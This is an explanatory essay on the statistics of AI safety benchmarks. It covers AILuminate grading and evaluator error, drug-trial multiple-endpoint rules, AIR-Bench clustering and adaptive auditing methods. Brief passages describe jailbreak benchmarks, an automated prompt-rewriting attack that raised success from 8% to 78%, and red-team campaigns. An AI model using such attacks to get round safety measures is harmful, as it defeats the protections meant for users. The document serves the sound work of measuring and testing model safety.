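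For version 1.0, MLCommons asked its suppliers for new prompts but let them write variations on a new prompt as long as the results weren't essentially the same. The 1,000 prompts per hazard may therefore also give somewhat less information than 1,000 independent ones. Ghosh and colleagues include a questionnaire on ways a benchmark can become unreliable, such as having too few prompts to find rare but critical failures. One remedy it lists for this is to choose the number of prompts by statistical analysis. Checking a limit of 0.1% would take many more than 1,000 prompts per hazard, according to an analysis like the one above.

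Ghosh and colleagues suggest later versions of AILuminate could also grade systems by type of user or by the trick a prompt uses. Splitting each of the 12 hazards by the two types of user would give 24 groups of 500 prompts, as in the earlier example, where the corrected upper bound on a group's violation rate is 1.2% even if no violations are observed.

### Errors that more prompts don't remove

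Ghosh and colleagues name three sources of uncertainty: the choice of prompts, chance variation in a system's responses, and mistakes by the evaluator, which they consider the largest. This is plausible for scores of several percent. A hazard score of 10% has an upper confidence bound of just under 12%, so the choice of prompts matters little. It matters much more at a score of 0.1%, or one violation in 1,000 prompts, where the bound is 0.47%, nearly five times the score.

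The evaluator can make two kinds of mistake. Let r be the true violation rate, m the share of violating responses that the evaluator misses, and f the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly marks as violations. The expected score is then

r·(1 − m) + (1 − r)·f

MLCommons designed the evaluator to keep m low, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that f is high as a result. If f were 1%, a system that never gave a harmful response would still score about 1%, ten times the 0.1% limit for an Excellent grade. A system can realistically earn that grade only if the evaluator wrongly marks no more than about one in a thousand acceptable responses as harmful. This may be part of the reason no system in the first results earned an Excellent.

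MLCommons' Q&A page *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* states that the benchmark has enough prompts to limit the effect of false judgements. More prompts do average out the random part of the error, but they only bring the score closer to the value of the formula, which differs from the true rate unless the two kinds of mistake happen to cancel.

The relative grades are less affected, because the same evaluator also judges the reference systems. Ghosh and colleagues expect this to remove much of the bias, but some remains because safe responses wrongly marked as unsafe raise both scores and bring their ratio closer to 1. Suppose a system has a true rate of 5%, the reference has 15%, f is 5% and m is zero. The true ratio is 0.33, which is a Very Good. The measured scores are 9.75% and 19.25%, a ratio of 0.51, so the system gets a Good.

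A bound computed from the evaluator's verdicts limits only the rate of violations the evaluator marks. To bound the true rate, the tester has to divide that bound by 1 − m, where m is the share of violations the evaluator misses. If the evaluator misses 20% of violations, the corrected bound of 0.55% becomes 0.68%. The tester has to estimate m from responses that humans have checked, which adds uncertainty.

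Ghosh and colleagues use the evaluator's two error rates to calculate a range for each score. They report that the range can cover several grades and widens as a system gets worse. The range doesn't include the other two sources of uncertainty, so the full range would be wider.

Another limitation is that the evaluator marks a response as a violation whatever kind of harm it contains, and MLCommons counts it under the prompt's hazard. In an example from Ghosh and colleagues, a defamation prompt leads to a response that contains no defamation but helps with a non-violent crime, and this counts against the system's defamation score. A response that endorses violence against people of a certain race belongs under both hate and violent crimes, but it counts only once.

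A bound for defamation therefore limits how often defamation prompts lead to a violation of any kind. It doesn't limit how often the system defames people, because the system could also do so in response to other prompts. Ghosh and colleagues say that future versions may sort violations by the content of the response. Each of the twelve bounds would then use all 12,000 prompts, and would be about 0.05% if there were no violations. But each bound would apply to the average over all kinds of prompts, not to the prompts most likely to provoke that harm.

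### Later versions and results

MLCommons announced version 1.1, which added French, at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025 (TechBullion, *MLCommons Enhances AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities*). The French edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists one system as Very Good and two as Good. It also lists three systems, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, whose developers forbade testing or asked MLCommons to leave out the results. If developers with poor results are more likely to opt out, the published grades may make the field look better than it is. According to the page, a good result only means that the test found no critical weaknesses.

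By June 2026 the grading scale hadn't changed. MLCommons still set the limit for Excellent at 0.1% and used 12,000 official prompts per language. It had also added a draft benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a system's safety measures. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* covers 39 anonymous systems. On ordinary prompts, three earned a Very Good and none an Excellent. On jailbreak prompts, none did better than Good, and 35 received a lower grade than on ordinary prompts, 29 of them by one grade and six by two. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) states that safety fell for all tested models. The two findings are compatible because a system can become less safe without dropping a grade.

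Both benchmarks use a fixed set of prompts, but a determined attacker can adapt to a particular system. Ghosh and colleagues describe an early experiment by the company PRISM Eval in which automatically rewriting prompts raised their success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. A confidence bound from the official test can't cover such an attacker, however many prompts the test contains, because the attacker's prompts come from a different population.

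## Drug trials in which every endpoint must succeed

To hold all twelve AILuminate hazards to a limit of 0.1%, a tester needs 2,995 prompts per hazard without a violation for one kind of claim and 5,478 for another. The larger number includes the Bonferroni correction, and drug regulators have specified when a test doesn't need it. A drug trial usually measures several *endpoints*, outcomes such as pain, survival or the ability to walk. Each endpoint has its own test, as each group does in a safety evaluation, and each test gives an ineffective drug another chance to look effective by luck.

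Regulators usually accept a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding a benefit on one endpoint. If a drug has no effect on any of ten independent endpoints, each tested at that level, the chance of at least one false success is about 22%. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) gives the example of a burn treatment for which either faster wound closure or less scarring would be enough for approval. An ineffective treatment then has two chances to succeed, so the trial needs a correction for multiple testing.

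FDA may require a migraine drug to increase both the share of patients who are free of pain two hours after taking it and the share who are free of their most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea or sensitivity to light. FDA calls endpoints *co-primary* when a drug must succeed on every one of them, and it requires no correction for testing several because the drug has only one way to succeed. A drug that relieves pain but does nothing for nausea passes only if the nausea test gives a false positive, which has a probability of 2.5%. If the drug does nothing at all, both tests must give false positives, which is even less likely.

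EMEA's *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (2002) applies the same rule to Alzheimer's disease and to medicines that combine two substances, which have to work better than either substance alone. EMEA, now called the European Medicines Agency, had drafted newer guidance by 2017, according to *Regulatory issues with multiplicity in drug approval* (2017).

### Three claims and their corrections

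The burn and migraine examples differ in what the company wants to say afterwards. The same is true of a safety test with twelve groups, where a tester could want to make any of these claims:

| Claim | Example | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Every group is below its limit | All twelve failure rates are below 0.1% | None, if the tester claims nothing when any group fails |
| Each group's own bound holds, all together | Weapons is below 0.76%, and each of the other eleven groups is below 0.55% | Bonferroni |
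| Particular groups are below the limit, and the others are left open | Hate and fraud are below 0.5%, and nothing is certain about the other ten | Holm's procedure or another closed test |

All three are claims that a group is safe. Many drug trials also run numerous tests on side effects, solely to flag possible harms. EMEA considers correcting for multiple tests counterproductive there, because it would make real harms harder to notice.

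### Why the claim about every group needs no correction

Suppose the claim is false, so at least one group has a failure rate at or above its limit. Pick one such group and call it j. The tester doesn't know which group j is, but it is fixed before the test begins, because it depends on the system and not on the test data. An all-must-pass test certifies the system only if every group passes, so group j has to pass too. Its own test lets a bad group through with probability at most α, and therefore

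P(certify) ≤ P(group j passes) ≤ α

This argument doesn't depend on the number of groups. It also requires no assumption about how the results in different groups depend on each other, so the groups can overlap. The prompts within each group still have to be independent draws.

The same reasoning gives a number as well as a verdict. Compute an ordinary 95% upper bound for each group, without any correction, and let M be the largest of them. Now let j be the group with the highest true failure rate, r_j, and let U_j be its bound. M is at least as large as U_j, so r_j can be above M only if it is also above U_j:

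P(r_j > M) ≤ P(r_j > U_j) ≤ 5%

Since no group has a higher failure rate than j, the tester can be 95% confident that every group's failure rate is at most M.

In the earlier example with 1,000 prompts in each of twelve groups and no failures, M is 0.30%, about the same as the limit from the pooled failure rate. Two failures in the same group raise both to 0.63%. The Bonferroni-corrected bounds are then lower for the eleven groups without failures, because the correction lets different groups have different bounds. If the two failures are in different groups, the pooled limit is still 0.63% but M is only 0.47%. M also doesn't depend on the group shares. The tester again has to choose the method before seeing the results.

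### Upholstery fabric and AI agents

The statistician Roger Berger worked out the theory of this test for *acceptance sampling*, in which a buyer examines a sample to decide whether to accept a product. *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger, 1980; published in a journal in 1982) uses the example of upholstery fabric. An industry specification sets nine standards for it, including a breaking strength of 50 pounds, 15,000 cycles of abrasion, limits on shrinkage, and resistance to fire. Some of these are averages and others are pass rates, and some are probably correlated, so it would be very hard to model all nine together realistically, but it is easy to test each one separately. Berger thought the idea was too simple to be new, but he couldn't find it in the literature on hypothesis testing or quality control. Statisticians now call it an *intersection-union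 test*.

Berger also proved that, under mild conditions, the risk of accepting a bad product can reach α. The risk is highest when a product just misses one standard and is excellent on all the others, because a product that misses many standards will probably fail at least one test. For a language model, the worst case would be a failure rate right at the limit for weapons prompts and almost no failures on anything else. This pattern is also the hardest to see in a pooled failure rate.

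Some people have suggested testing each co-primary endpoint at 6% or 7%, instead of the usual two-sided 5%, to make up for the difficulty of passing all of them. FDA rejects this because it would weaken the evidence on each endpoint. Berger's worst case shows why this matters, since a drug that works on one endpoint but not the other would have a correspondingly higher chance of approval.

There may not be a much better test of the same claim, either. Berger used a theorem from Lehmann's *Testing Multiparameter Hypotheses* (1952) to show that, under stricter conditions, this test is at least as likely to accept a good product as any other test in which a better measurement can never turn an acceptance into a rejection. The theorem is for continuous measurements, so it doesn't strictly cover counts of rare failures.

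The argument has recently appeared in work on AI agents, which are language models that act by using software tools. *CIVeX* (Rovai, 2026) describes a program that checks an agent's action, such as adding an index to a database, before the agent takes it. The program uses one or more candidate causal graphs, which are diagrams of which factors influence which, and calculates a lower confidence bound on the action's benefit under each. It allows the action only if every bound is at least zero. If the action is harmful and one of the graphs is correct, the program can allow it only when the bound from the correct graph is wrong, which should happen at most 5% of the time.

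Rovai concludes that this rule needs no union correction, because dividing α by the number of graphs would be necessary only if one favourable graph were enough. That seems right, although the proof in the appendix divides α anyway, which is safe. The experiments all use a single graph, so they don't test the rule with several. The guarantee also no longer holds if none of the candidate graphs is correct.

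### Saying which groups pass

In an all-must-pass test, if eleven groups pass and the twelfth fails, the tester can't use the uncorrected results to certify the eleven, because the selection of those groups depends on the data. To certify some groups and leave the rest open, the tester needs a procedure that limits the chance of certifying even one bad group. Holm's procedure does this and is one case of a general method called *closed testing*.

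The tester considers all 4,095 possible collections of the twelve groups, from single groups to all twelve together. For each collection, the tester uses a 5%-level test of the hypothesis that all its groups are bad, meaning at or above the limit. The tester certifies a group only after rejecting this hypothesis for every collection that contains it.

To see why this works, let B be the set of all groups that really are bad. To certify any group in B, the tester must reject the hypothesis for B, among others. That hypothesis is true, so the tester rejects it with probability at most 5%. The chance of certifying even one bad group is therefore at most 5%, even with thousands of tests.

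Closed testing does not specify how to test each collection. If the tester rejects the hypothesis for a collection of s groups whenever its smallest p-value is at most α/s, the result is Holm's procedure. If the groups consist of separate, independently drawn prompts, the tester can instead add up the prompts and failures in each collection and use a binomial test on the totals.

The choice can matter a lot. Suppose each of twelve groups has 1,000 prompts with no failures, and the limit is 0.3%. Each group then has a p-value of 0.0496. Holm's procedure certifies none of them, because its first threshold is 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. The pooled test gives a p-value of 0.0025 for any two groups together and smaller values for larger collections. The single-group p-values are also just below 0.05, so the tester certifies all twelve.

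If the system fails on one weapons prompt, the pooled version doesn't certify weapons (p = 0.20) but still certifies the other eleven groups, because the p-value for weapons paired with one clean group is 0.017. With two weapons failures, that pair's p-value rises to 0.062, and the tester can't certify any group. Holm's procedure, at a limit of 0.55%, certifies the eleven clean groups even if the system fails on every weapons prompt. The pooled version therefore suits a system that the tester expects to do well in every group, while Holm's procedure suits one that may have a single bad group.

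A tester who can rank the groups beforehand has a third option, which both regulators accept for ranked endpoints. The tester tests the most important group at the full 5%, moves to the next only if that group passes, and stops at the first failure. The proof is the same as for the all-must-pass test. The tester can certify a bad group only if the highest-ranked bad group passes its own test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. But if the top-ranked group fails, the tester can't certify any of the others, however good their results are.

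None of these procedures lets the tester report an uncorrected bound for each certified group. EMEA warns, in discussing trials that compare several treatments, that the usual confidence intervals are generally too narrow to use with closed tests. For example, a group with no failures in 2,000 prompts has an uncorrected bound of 0.15%, but if a closed test certifies that group at a limit of 0.5%, the tester can claim only the 0.5% limit.

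### How often a good system fails

Good systems and good drugs often fail the all-must-pass test. In an FDA example, an effective drug has an 80% chance of success on each of two independent endpoints, so its chance of success on both is only 64%. Raising that to about 80% requires roughly a 90% chance on each. FDA therefore advises companies to think carefully before using more than two co-primary endpoints, unless the additional ones are clinically very important.

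With twelve independent groups that each pass with probability 90%, all twelve pass only 28% of the time. For an 80% chance that all twelve pass, each group needs about a 98.2% chance. The chance that all pass is higher if results in different groups tend to be good or bad together, and at best it equals the chance for the weakest group. EMEA notes that in the worst case the separate chances of failing add up. So if each of the twelve groups fails by bad luck at most 1.67% of the time, the whole test fails by bad luck at most 20% of the time, whether or not the groups are independent.

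FDA says a trial can avoid multiple tests by combining outcomes into one *composite endpoint*, such as a heart attack, a stroke or death, whichever comes first. This needs no correction and gives the trial more events to count. But like a pooled failure rate, it can hide differences between its parts. In a trial of the drug losartan in people with diabetes and kidney disease, 52% of the first events were a doubling in the blood level of a substance that indicates kidney damage, 19% were kidney failure and 29% were deaths. A drug can improve such a total mainly by reducing the least serious outcome, and FDA warns that it could even make a more serious one worse.

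A test that allows no failures rejects most good systems, as the AILuminate calculation showed. Suppose a system is tested on 2,995 prompts in each of twelve groups, with a failure rate limit of 0.1% per group, and its true failure rate is 0.02% in every group. The chance of seeing no failures is 55% in a single group, but only about 0.08% across all twelve.

A larger sample with some failures allowed solves this. *Attribute Sampling Plans* explains that a quality-control sampling plan has two numbers, the sample size n and the *acceptance number* c, which is the largest number of failures that still counts as a pass. For each c, the tester chooses n so that a group with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% has at most a 5% chance of passing. The plans in this table all give the same protection against a bad group, and the last two columns are for the system with a true failure rate of 0.02% everywhere.

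| Failures allowed per group | Prompts per group | Prompts in total | Chance that one group passes | Chance that all twelve pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 35,940 | 55% | 0.08% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 57,000 | 75% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 7,760 | 93,120 | 93% | 41% |
| 5 | 10,520 | 126,240 | 98% | 78% |
| 7 | 13,150 | 157,800 | 99% | 93% |

With about four times the minimum number of prompts, an almost certain failure becomes a likely pass. The number required depends strongly on how far the system's true rate is below the limit. At a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, a system tested under the plan in the last row would pass in all twelve groups less than 1% of the time. The tester would need around 40,000 prompts per group for the system to have about a three in four chance of passing in all twelve.

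Skipping the Bonferroni correction also makes good systems more likely to pass. In the AILuminate plan that allows three violations per hazard, a tester who claims only that every hazard passes needs 7,760 prompts per hazard instead of about 11,200. With fewer prompts, a system with a true violation rate of 0.01% on every hazard passes about 91% of the time instead of 72%.

### What the tester has to fix beforehand

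The proof of the all-must-pass test assumes that the tester fixed the groups and limits before seeing the data. The FDA asks companies to specify every endpoint and analysis in advance, and not to change the plan after learning which patients received the drug. The EMEA recommends a cautious method such as Bonferroni for multiple tests that nobody foresaw.

Dropping the groups that fail invalidates the guarantee. If twenty groups all have failure rates exactly at the limit and their results are independent, at least one passes about 64% of the time. A developer who reports only the groups that passed could then publish results with no failed tests, even though every group's failure rate is at the limit.

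Choosing limits after the test is just as bad when each group can have its own limit. The tester could set each limit just above that group's uncorrected bound, and every group would pass. This is equivalent to publishing twelve separate 95% bounds as if they all held simultaneously with 95% confidence. The tester can choose a single limit for all groups after the test, as long as it is no lower than M, the largest of the uncorrected bounds.

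Testers also can't repeat the test until every group passes. This is more tempting with language models than with drugs, because a new set of prompts costs far less than a new trial. A system with one group exactly at the limit and no failures in the others passes each test about 5% of the time, but in ten tests with fresh prompts it passes at least once about 40% of the time. Retesting only the group that failed doesn't avoid the problem, because that group then has two chances and passes at least one nearly 10% of the time.

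Developers have good reasons to test again, for example after fixing a problem that the first test found. They can plan for this by dividing the error probability over the attempts, with 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and half the previous share for each later one. The sum never exceeds 5%, so by the union bound the chance of ever certifying a bad version stays below 5%. With a limit of 0.1% and no failures allowed, the first attempt takes 3,688 prompts per group instead of 2,995, and each further attempt takes about 690 more than the one before. Every attempt needs newly drawn prompts, because a system that developers have corrected using the old prompts will do better on them than on others of the same kind.

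## Public safety test suites: how few prompts each category gets

AILuminate's 1,000 prompts per hazard are a lot for a public safety test. Other suites cover many more kinds of harm with far fewer prompts for each. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *AIR-BENCH 2024*, tested language models on 314 risk categories, which several of them had compiled from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies. The list is long because the categories are narrow. Suicide, cutting and eating disorders are separate categories, and privacy alone has 72, one for each combination of eight kinds of violation and nine kinds of data.

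The test has 5,694 prompts, or about 18 per category. If a model refuses all 18 prompts in one category, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate there is 15%. The Bonferroni correction for 314 categories lowers each bound's error probability to 0.016%, which raises the bound to 38%. A model that failed on 15% of prompts in every category would still, by chance, have no failures in about 17 of the 314 categories.

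Zeng and colleagues also group the 314 categories into 45 broader ones, and those into 16. The table shows the bounds at each level after a test with no failures, if the prompts are spread evenly.

| Level | Prompts per category | Bound for one category alone | Bound for all together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole test | 5,694 | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 16 categories | 356 | 0.84% | 1.6% |
| 45 categories | 127 | 2.3% | 5.2% |
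| 314 categories | 18 | 15% | 38% |

The broader categories have tighter bounds, but they can hide differences between the narrow ones. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, refused 70% of requests to make automated decisions about people. It refused more than 90% of those about insurance, profiling and social scoring, but fewer than 20% of those about housing and employment.

Eighteen prompts are enough to flag a category as bad as those last two. If a model refuses only 3 of 18 independent prompts, the lower bound on its failure rate is 39%, even after correcting for all 314 categories. But showing with simultaneous bounds that every category has a failure rate below 1% would take 871 prompts per category with no failures, or about 273,000 prompts in total.

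### Three versions of the same request

Even 18 is probably too high a count of the different requests in a typical category. Zeng and colleagues used language models to write 5 to 10 base prompts per category, 1,873 in all, and edited them by hand. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the base prompts in an uncommon dialect and with an appeal to authority, such as a claim that experts endorse the request. The final number of prompts is almost exactly three times 1,873, so a typical category seems to have about six different requests in three versions each.

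Survey statisticians have a standard correction for such clusters, called the *design effect*, which Kaur recommends for safety tests. Suppose each cluster has m prompts, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two prompts in the same cluster. If ρ is 0, the result on one version tells the tester nothing about the result on another. If ρ is 1, the model always fails on all versions or on none. For independent prompts, the variance of the number of failures in a cluster is m·r(1 − r), where r is the failure rate. Correlation adds ρ·r(1 − r) for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of prompts, so the total is m·r(1 − r) multiplied by

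1 + (m − 1)ρ

The *effective sample size* is the number of prompts divided by this factor. In the earlier example, where the thousand prompts are ten rewordings each of a hundred prompts, a ρ of 0.1 gives a design effect of 1.9 and an effective sample size of 526. The bound after no failures rises from 0.30% to 0.57%. With a ρ of 0.5, the bound is 1.6%.

For a category in AIR-Bench with six base prompts in three versions, the correction gives these bounds after no failures:

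| Correlation ρ | Effective sample size | Bound for one category alone | Bound for all 314 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 15% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 15 | 18% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 28% | 62% |
| 1 | 6 | 39% | 77% |

Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into the binomial formula is only an approximation, because the design effect describes variance, not the chance of zero failures. A beta-binomial model, which draws each cluster's failure rate from a beta distribution, is more principled. For ρ = 0.5, it gives 25% for one category instead of 28%.

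A tester can't estimate ρ from a test without failures, because the results don't vary. The cautious choice is then to count only the base prompts. The rewrites are still useful, since they can show that a model refuses a request in standard English but not in dialect.

Clustering also affects comparisons between categories. Gemini 1.5 Flash refused all prompts about breaking into networks but only half of those about spear phishing (deceptive messages aimed at a particular person). If the true refusal rates were equal, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about once in 2,000 tests with 18 independent prompts per category, but about once in 11 tests with six.

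### Seven categories of 300 questions

SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, has fewer categories and more questions in each. Kaur describes a Chinese subset of 2,100 questions, with 300 in each of seven categories. If a model answers all of them correctly, the upper bound on its error rate is 0.14% for the whole subset, 1.0% for one category alone, and 1.6% for each category when all seven bounds must hold at once.

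These bounds cover errors on exam questions, but a model that knows the safe answer may still help with a harmful request. They also don't cover questions with highly sensitive keywords, which the subset leaves out because commercial providers filter them.

Kaur of APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security company, audited SafetyBench and seven other suites in a July 2026 preprint. The table shows five of them. The last two columns give the chance that a model with the stated failure rate completes the whole suite without a failure, assuming independent prompts.

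| Suite | Prompts | Upper bound after no failures | Chance of no failures at a true rate of 1% | Chance of no failures at a true rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1.2% | 8% | 78% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.95% | 4% | 73% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.75% | 2% | 67% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59% |
| SafetyBench subset | 2,100 | 0.14% | almost 0% | 12% |

Seven of the eight suites have at least the 299 prompts needed to show that a failure rate is below 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. Comparing two models can take even more. If one model fails on 1% of prompts and another on 0.5%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference takes about 3,700 prompts per model. The chance would be 15% with XSTest and 59% with SafetyBench. The suites also measure different things, as Kaur acknowledges. XSTest's 250 prompts, for example, are harmless requests that test whether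 a model refuses too much.

The audit uses the total size of each suite, as if all its prompts belonged to one category. The results for single categories are much weaker. HarmBench has seven categories, so an even split would give each about 57 prompts. With no failures, that would show only that one category's failure rate is below 5.1%, or that all seven rates are below 8.3%. SafetyBench has 300 questions per category, just above the 299 required for a single category. On AIR-Bench, a model with a true failure rate of 1% in a category would show no failures there 83% of the time.

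### How rare a harm a benchmark can rule out

Kaur also asks how far a clean result should change a reader's beliefs. The calculation compares two hypotheses about a category: either the model fails at a rate p, or it fails at half that rate. (Safety reports most often claim an improvement of 50%, according to Kaur.) The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of a clean result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

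[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n

A ratio close to 1 means that the result is almost equally likely under both hypotheses, so it is weak evidence. With AdvBench's 520 prompts and p = 1%, the ratio is 0.07. A reader who thought the two hypotheses equally likely would lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. With p = 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77, and the probability falls only to 44%.

The table shows how many independent prompts a tester must run without a failure to support each claim. The second row is for the ordinary 95% bound.

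| Claim | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The odds of the higher rate fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| The true rate is below the stated rate, with 95% confidence | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| The odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| The odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Kaur assumes that a tester can run at most 100,000 independent prompts. For rates below about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000, a clean result on that many prompts would cut the odds by less than half, so Kaur concludes that developers need other kinds of evidence for such harms. The paper doesn't claim that any particular harm is this rare, because the rates for catastrophic harms are largely unmeasured.

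This limit depends on several choices. If the tester wants the odds to fall by a factor of ten, it rises to about 0.005%. If the alternative is a model that never fails, instead of one that fails half as often, it falls to 0.0007%. Running 100,000 prompts without a failure would still show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.003%. This upper bound requires no assumption about the true rate, unlike the likelihood ratio, which depends on a rate that nobody knows before the test. Kaur's assumed rates come from published estimates, which Kaur acknowledges are sparse.

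Kaur makes the surprising claim that a clean result can be stronger evidence than an observed failure. With 520 prompts, this is true when p, the higher of the two failure rates being compared, is above about 0.13%. But above about 0.27%, a single failure is itself evidence for the lower rate, because we would expect more failures at the higher rate. So p must be between about 0.13% and 0.27% for a failure to be evidence for the higher rate and still be weaker evidence than a clean result.

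The limit also assumes that testers send independent prompts and count failures. Kim and colleagues needed up to 156 times fewer samples on one arithmetic template by concentrating on the versions most likely to fail and correcting for that bias. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that steers a model to give rare harmful answers more often, then uses those answers to estimate how often the original model would give them. Kaur accepts that a method whose testing effort grows more slowly than 1/p would move the limit. But estimates from such methods rest on more assumptions than a clean binomial test does.

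Testing with skilled attackers is another way to get more evidence from fewer trials. Suppose a red team would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. In Kaur's calculation, one failed campaign then gives as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts at p = 0.1%. But if the team would also succeed 85% of the time against an acceptable model, even five failed campaigns give less evidence than that. These success rates are hypothetical, and a tester would have to measure them on reference models. A campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the attackers send, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones.

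### Dividing a fixed number of prompts

Testers with a fixed number of prompts can still choose how to divide them among user groups. Suppose four groups make up 70%, 20%, 9% and 1% of a model's use, and the tester can run 6,000 prompts in total. The bounds in the table assume no failures, and the group bounds hold simultaneously with 95% confidence.

| Group's share of use | Prompts, in proportion to use | Bound | Prompts, in equal shares | Bound |
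|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4,200 | 0.10% | 1,500 | 0.29% |
| 20% | 1,200 | 0.36% | 1,500 | 0.29% |
| 9% | 540 | 0.81% | 1,500 | 0.29% |
| 1% | 60 | 7.0% | 1,500 | 0.29% |
| Aggregate | 6,000 | 0.05% | 6,000 | 0.14% |

Proportional shares suit the aggregate failure rate, because the test then has the same mix as real use. Equal shares suit the worst group, since the largest bound depends on the smallest group. They make the aggregate bound almost three times as high, but they reduce the largest group bound by a factor of 24. (With equal shares, the aggregate bound is higher because the worst case puts all failures in the 70% group, which has only 1,500 prompts.)

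Equal shares are best when the tester expects few or no failures and wants low bounds everywhere, but measuring each group's rate precisely requires a different split. *An active learning framework for multi-group mean estimation* (Aznag, Cummings and Elmachtoub, 2025) starts from the variance of a group's estimate, σ²/n, where n is the group's sample size and σ² is the variance of a single result. To minimise the sum of these variances, each group should get prompts in proportion to σ, a rule known as Neyman allocation. To minimise the largest variance, each should get prompts in proportion to σ². For a failure rate r, σ² is r(1 − r), which is close to r when failures are rare. Groups that fail more often should therefore get more prompts.

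Suppose twelve groups share 12,000 prompts, and one fails at 1% while the others fail at 0.1%. The second rule gives the bad group about 5,690 prompts and each of the others about 570. Compared with equal shares, this lowers the standard error of the bad group's estimate from 0.31 percentage points to 0.13. But it raises the corrected upper bound for any other group with no observed failures from 0.55% to 0.95%. The best way to divide the prompts therefore depends on whether the tester wants to measure the worst group's failure rate or certify the good groups.

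The tester doesn't know the failure rates in advance, so Aznag and colleagues propose an algorithm, *Variance-UCB*, that learns them during the test. Before each new case, it calculates an upper confidence bound on every group's σ. If the aim is to minimise the largest variance, the algorithm squares each bound, divides by the group's number of cases so far and picks the group with the highest result. Without the upper bound, a group with no failures in its first few cases would have an estimated σ of zero and might never get another prompt. As the total number of cases grows, the largest variance approaches the lowest value possible if every σ were known in advance.

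Other adaptive methods are designed to estimate the overall average. *TS-Neyman* (2026) adjusts each group's share of the prompts during the test, while *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) uses another model to predict which questions will be difficult. The second method beat uniform sampling, but it was tested only on questions whose answers a program can check. Neyman's rule for an average multiplies σ by the group's share of cases, so small groups get few prompts. A group with 1% of cases and ten times the failure rate of all others would get only about 3% of the prompts.

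### Letting early results steer later ones

The binomial formula assumes that the tester fixed the number of prompts before seeing any results. Suppose a tester wants to certify a group at a limit of 0.3%, draws 1,000 prompts, and draws another 1,000 only if there are failures. If the tester calculates an ordinary 95% bound each time, a group whose true failure rate is exactly 0.3% passes 5.7% of the time instead of 5%. The error grows with every additional check. A tester who checks after every prompt, with no limit on the number of prompts, will eventually certify such a group.

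The tester can avoid this in two simple ways. One is to use the first round only to choose the shares, then calculate the bounds only from fresh prompts in the second round. The other is to fix the two possible sample sizes beforehand, here 1,000 and 2,000, and split the error probability between them, as with planned repeats of a test. With 2.5% for each, the bound after 1,000 prompts with no failures is 0.37% instead of 0.30%.

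Several recent methods adjust after every result, and some can save a lot of testing. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) reports that with only 50 trials from a set of 824, its best method found 86% of the failures a perfectly informed tester could find, weighted by impact. Spreading the trials evenly found 25%. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) repeats JailbreakBench prompts to find which ones a model refuses often enough. Its adaptive method saved 54–84% of the budget at some thresholds because it soon stopped repeating prompts that the model almost always refused. These methods are good at finding failures or sorting prompts, but a tester can't put their failure counts into the ordinary binomial formula, because the methods choose cases based on earlier results.

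*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses a different calculation that lets the tester choose the next group, or stop, at any time. Suppose the limit is a failure rate of 17%, and the tester suspects that one group's rate is 37%. The tester starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 0.37/0.17, or about 2.18, after each failure, and by 0.63/0.83, or about 0.76, after each success. If the group's true rate is exactly 17%, the average multiplier is 0.17 × 2.18 + 0.83 × 0.76 = 1, and if the rate is lower, the average is below 1. So if every group is within the limit, the score doesn't grow on average, whichever groups the tester chooses. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, so a tester who sees a score of 20 can conclude that some group is above the limit. Four failures in a row at the start would raise the score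 to about 22.

One test of this method used a program that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and drug use, from clinical notes. The data had 28 categories and 2,268 comparisons with human answers. The program's answers matched the human ones 88% of the time overall, but between 58% and 100% in individual categories. An automated auditor without access to the categories learned to concentrate on those with low agreement. In some experiments, the method reached a conclusion after about 20 cases.

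A system that passes such a search can still be unsafe. In simulations with a failing group, weaker search strategies often passed the system because they rarely looked at that group. Zhou and colleagues prove that passing rules out a failing group only if the search would eventually find one, and only as the budget grows without limit. Their experiments looked only for groups that made up at least 5% of cases.

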